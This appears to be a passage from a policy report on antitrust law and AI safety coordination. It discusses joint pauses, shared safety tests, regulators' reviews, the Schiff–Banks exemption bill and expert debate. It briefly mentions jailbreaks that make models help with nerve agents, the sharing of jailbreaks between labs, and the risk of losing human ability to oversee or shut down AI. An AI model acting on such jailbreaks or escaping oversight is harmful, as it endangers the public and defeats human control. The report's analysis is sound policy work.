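Suppose a six-month pause would cost a company $3 billion in lost sales if its rivals kept going, but only $500 million if they paused too. The company expects the pause to save it $1 billion in lawsuits and repairs, so it would lose $2 billion by pausing alone and gain $500 million by pausing with its rivals. If it pauses, a plaintiff can plausibly argue that its rivals promised to do the same. If the expected saving were $4 billion, the company would gain by pausing whatever its rivals did, so the pause would not suggest such a promise. The usual argument for coordination, that no company can afford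 to slow down alone, is therefore also a plaintiff's best evidence that the developers coordinated.

A company that wants to pause should therefore record its own reasons at the time and not make the pause conditional on what rivals do. Pausing until it has fixed a fault is a decision about its own product, but saying it will stop if rivals stop invites them to agree.

A common safety test adopted by a standards body is the most defensible of the three joint promises, particularly if independent experts set the pass mark, any developer can take the test and a company may release its model as soon as it passes. Some models will come out later as a result, but the companies have not agreed on a date, and each still gains by making a safe model sooner than its rivals. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety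 work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

An agreement to use a common safety test could still be unlawful, depending on its details. If the members only publish their results, buyers get more information and lose no choices. But if the members promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to refuse to sell it, and they would need to explain why publishing the result was not enough. That is easier to explain for a test that mainly protects customers than for one that mainly protects the public. A court would also be suspicious if the largest developers chose a test that only they could afford to run.

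The third promise, in which several companies agree not to train larger models for six months, is the most likely to be unlawful. It would limit what they produce and when, whether or not a particular model is dangerous. It would forbid a larger model with good safeguards but allow the sale of a smaller one with none, and buyers would learn nothing about the safety of either. The companies could argue that they had restricted research rather than sales, and that such a novel arrangement called for a full review. But their real justification would be that competition was moving too fast for safety, and in 1978 the Court refused to consider that kind of justification.

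In the EU, the same pause would probably count as a restriction by object, because it limits production and technical development. The companies could still try to meet the four conditions for an exemption, and could argue that they were still competing through their existing models. But they would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and a common safety test is an obvious milder measure. The waiver Amodei requested from the US government would not help them in the EU, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that Europe has nobody to ask for an equivalent.

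O'Keefe's argument would probably not protect the six-month pact, because it depends on the special treatment of professions, and the footnote in *Goldfarb* distinguishes a profession from a business. AI companies are businesses, with an obvious financial interest in how fast their rivals move. The pact also limits output directly and does not correct buyers' ignorance, so it meets none of his three premises. Having the companies' engineers sign instead would change little if executives had settled the terms, since a court could look at who had really made the agreement.

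A code that engineers wrote for themselves would be closer to what O'Keefe had in mind, but it might not slow anyone down. AI engineers generally need no licence to work, so expulsion from a professional body would not threaten their careers as it might a doctor's. For companies, *Allied Tube* is a more useful precedent than the cases on professions, because its remarks about safety standards apply to private associations in general. Those remarks support agreeing on a shared safety test much more strongly than agreeing to pause development.

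By the end of November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. It also listed steps that Anthropic was taking unilaterally in the meantime. Neither approach requires a private agreement between rivals, because companies would be obeying a statute in the first case and acting alone in the second.

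## What have regulators done, and would an exemption or guidance help?

Regulators have investigated several partnerships between AI developers and the technology companies that fund them, but the investigations were about investment and control, not safety. The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report raised concerns but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

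In these deals a cloud company invests billions of dollars in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's computing services. The FTC's staff worried that the deals would make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and costly for the funded developer to switch cloud providers. They also worried that the investor would see sensitive technical and business information that its competitors could not.

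The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether such partnerships amounted to mergers. In September 2024 it closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had "material influence" over Anthropic, because the deal fell below the threshold for UK merger control. It also found that Microsoft and the French developer Mistral remained separate companies. The AI Now Institute's *III. Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* (2024), which criticises big technology companies, says the CMA "simply threw in the towel".

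The CMA's later reviews ended similarly. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not taken control of it. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up, as a merger, but allowed it.

In a merger review, regulators examine who controls a company, which doesn't change when two developers test each other's models. The reviews are therefore weak evidence of whether a regulator would accept joint testing or an agreed delay. The FTC staff's worry about sensitive information is more relevant. Google invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and a safety report that explained how Anthropic's model works could give Google the same kind of advantage.

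### Official positions in 2026

The FTC and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these included "antitrust safety zones" to make the agencies' decisions more predictable. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

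In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Ferguson said the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark", according to the FTC. The possible topics the agencies listed as examples included algorithmic pricing and data sharing, but not AI safety. Several research groups asked them to cover AI security anyway. The comment period closed in April, and the agencies were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

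Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration in the AI industry did not seem to be a problem and that enforcers should be wary of intervening (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). In April, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also wanted companies to stay within the law when they shared information and collaborated (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

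Officials became more openly sceptical in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking for an antitrust waiver for safety talks. Three days later, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He objected that regulation could keep new competitors out while an exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep challengers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

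In September, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Europe's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that developers should slow down together. Developers that wanted an exemption under Article 101(3) would have to prove the benefits of cooperation to an authority whose chief doubts that competition increases risk.

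### Has fear of antitrust law stopped any cooperation?

The most specific example concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using deceptive methods to do this on an industrial scale. The evidence is spread across many companies, so each sees only part of it.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his remarks as evidence that the law deters useful cooperation.

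But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). Legal fears seem to have limited this cooperation but not prevented it.

Antitrust law is a plausible reason to limit cooperation to detection. If OpenAI warns Google about a suspicious group of accounts, Google can still decide for itself whether to serve them. But if the two companies agree to cut off the same customers, the agreement starts to look like a boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as per se illegal.

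The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, since it helps rivals offer similar models more cheaply. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) says he is not lobbying for any particular policy, but he asks for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. An antitrust exemption would not settle the export control question.

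Other evidence of deterrence is weaker. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers when speaking off the record. It also quotes a 2024 Institute for Law & AI analysis predicting that risk-averse legal teams would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they mostly tested models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this, but companies have obvious commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals.

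Neither Felstead nor Just Security identifies a planned pause or joint safety test that a company abandoned on legal advice. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. SpaceXAI, for instance, has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, even though the forum's members face the same antitrust law. OpenAI's chief executive said in September that his company would not wait for an exemption, so legal uncertainty does not deter everyone.

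In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department found that some businesses hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because of advice that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies responded by stating that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of this kind. This precedent makes the AI companies' similar complaint easier to believe, though there is little direct evidence for it.

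### What the possible remedies would protect against

Developers already have several ways to reduce their legal risk. Miller, a practising lawyer, points out that these offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The table compares two existing procedures with new guidelines and the exemption that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed in July 2026.

| Remedy | What companies gain | Who supervises | Main weakness |
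|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it now intends to challenge a proposal | The Justice Department, before the companies act | Often takes months; others can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason review, and actual instead of triple damages | Companies notify the agencies; courts judge the venture | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
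| New guidelines | A general account of how the agencies judge collaborations | The FTC and the Justice Department | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Schiff–Banks exemption | A defence against antitrust claims | The Justice Department receives notice of delays; courts decide whether the exemption applies | Companies must prove their purpose |

The Justice Department's business review letters and the FTC's advisory opinions are slow, so they suit plans that can wait. Developers that want to adopt a common safety test could describe it to the Justice Department and hold off until they hear back. But if a researcher finds a phrase that gets several companies' models to help make a nerve agent, the companies need to talk that day.

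The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures, and Felstead thinks it could cover well-drafted safety collaborations, including joint experiments and exchanges of research information. The Act would reduce damages from triple the loss to the loss itself, so if an unlawful agreement cost subscribers $24 million, they could recover $24 million instead of $72 million. But full protection depends on notifying the agencies, which suits a formal venture better than a quick call between researchers.

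The Act would not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that companies can show are linked to reducing risk, under a transparent process with time limits and review. Companies could then agree to a restriction in response to a newly discovered dangerous capability, but not out of a general wish to slow down.

New guidelines could reassure more companies than a letter about one project, and the agencies could issue them without Congress. The agencies have also issued statements on particular problems, including one on collaboration during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a statement on AI, they could say, for example, that they do not object to companies sharing jailbreaks as long as the companies leave out prices and release dates.

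Neither guidelines nor a business review letter would stop a private lawsuit like the one subscribers brought against four AI companies in September. The agencies can decide not to sue over a safety pause, but courts would still be bound by the Supreme Court's ruling in the engineers' case that danger to the public does not justify restraining competition.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress has already created an exemption for a similar problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, used it as a model for their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would cover cooperation on six kinds of risk:

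- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
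- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The bill goes much further than its sponsors' publicity suggests. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, provided they first send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, and its list of key provisions does not mention delaying models.

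In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill allows other purposes to play an "insubstantial part". Suppose three developers delay their next models by two months because tests show that the models can shut down power grids. One of them was already behind schedule, and its executives wrote to each other that the delay would help them catch up. That company might still win, but it would have to persuade the court that catching up was barely a reason for the agreement.

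The exemption would do more to help companies win lawsuits than to prevent them from being sued, because a defence of this kind usually depends on facts that a court cannot settle at the start of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs might still get access to the companies' internal documents, and the companies might still face years of legal costs.

The bill does not require the Justice Department to approve a delay or set a maximum length for one. The public could not obtain the companies' notice under freedom of information law, so customers might not know about the agreement. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

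An administration that opposed a pause could use that last provision. If American developers paused for six months, the attorney general might argue that China would catch up and deploy dangerous AI sooner. A court would then have to compare the danger of racing with the danger of falling behind, although antitrust judges have no particular expertise in either.

The bill's exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing markets or exchanging price information. The bill does not repeat these limits for agreements to delay, but those agreements must be solely for safety, which should exclude an ordinary cartel. Because the sharing exemption does not permit boycotts, companies that jointly cut off a user suspected of distilling their models might have to show that they were limiting the use of AI to reduce a risk.

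Representative Bob Latta submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee with a different check. It would deny the exemption to companies if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were not acting in good faith. That would give the agencies more control but the companies less certainty, because their protection would depend on officials' judgment.

Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill. They had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before negotiations, but it had not become law by September (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

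### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that guidance is too weak and existing procedures are too slow. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, make this argument in Just Security. They add that developers may need to jointly limit access to powerful new models, because China could distil any one of them. A company that restricts its own model achieves little if a rival releases a similar one.

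Google, conservative think tanks and AI safety groups support the bill. So does Gail Slater of the think tank American Compass, who previously ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. She accepts that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thinks the bill minimises that risk. Anthropic has made a more modest request for clarity on "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", as quoted by Felstead. Guidance could answer much of that question.

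Opponents think companies would use an exemption to protect their profits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse", but they do not oppose safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers in November without names or a vote count, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold them. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. That flexibility also makes guidance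 less dependable for companies, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed.

One expert who opposed an exemption preferred regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives to keep AI safe. But regulation would take time to pass, and would not help two companies that found a new danger the law did not mention.

The bill's supporters rely heavily on national security, an argument with a mixed record in American antitrust law. O'Keefe examined such precedents in his 2020 study. The long dispute over AT&T, which once ran most of the American telephone system, shows how much can depend on who decides. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department objected that it needed the company's military work, and a 1956 settlement left the two together. In 1981 the Defense Department urged the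 Justice Department to drop a later case, but its antitrust chief refused, and AT&T agreed to a break-up the following January.

A statute would protect companies from changes of mind like these while it remained in force. Congress did not pass the 2015 cybersecurity law until 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance, and political objections have since held up its long-term renewal. Roll Call reports that a draft AI bill would extend the law until 2035.
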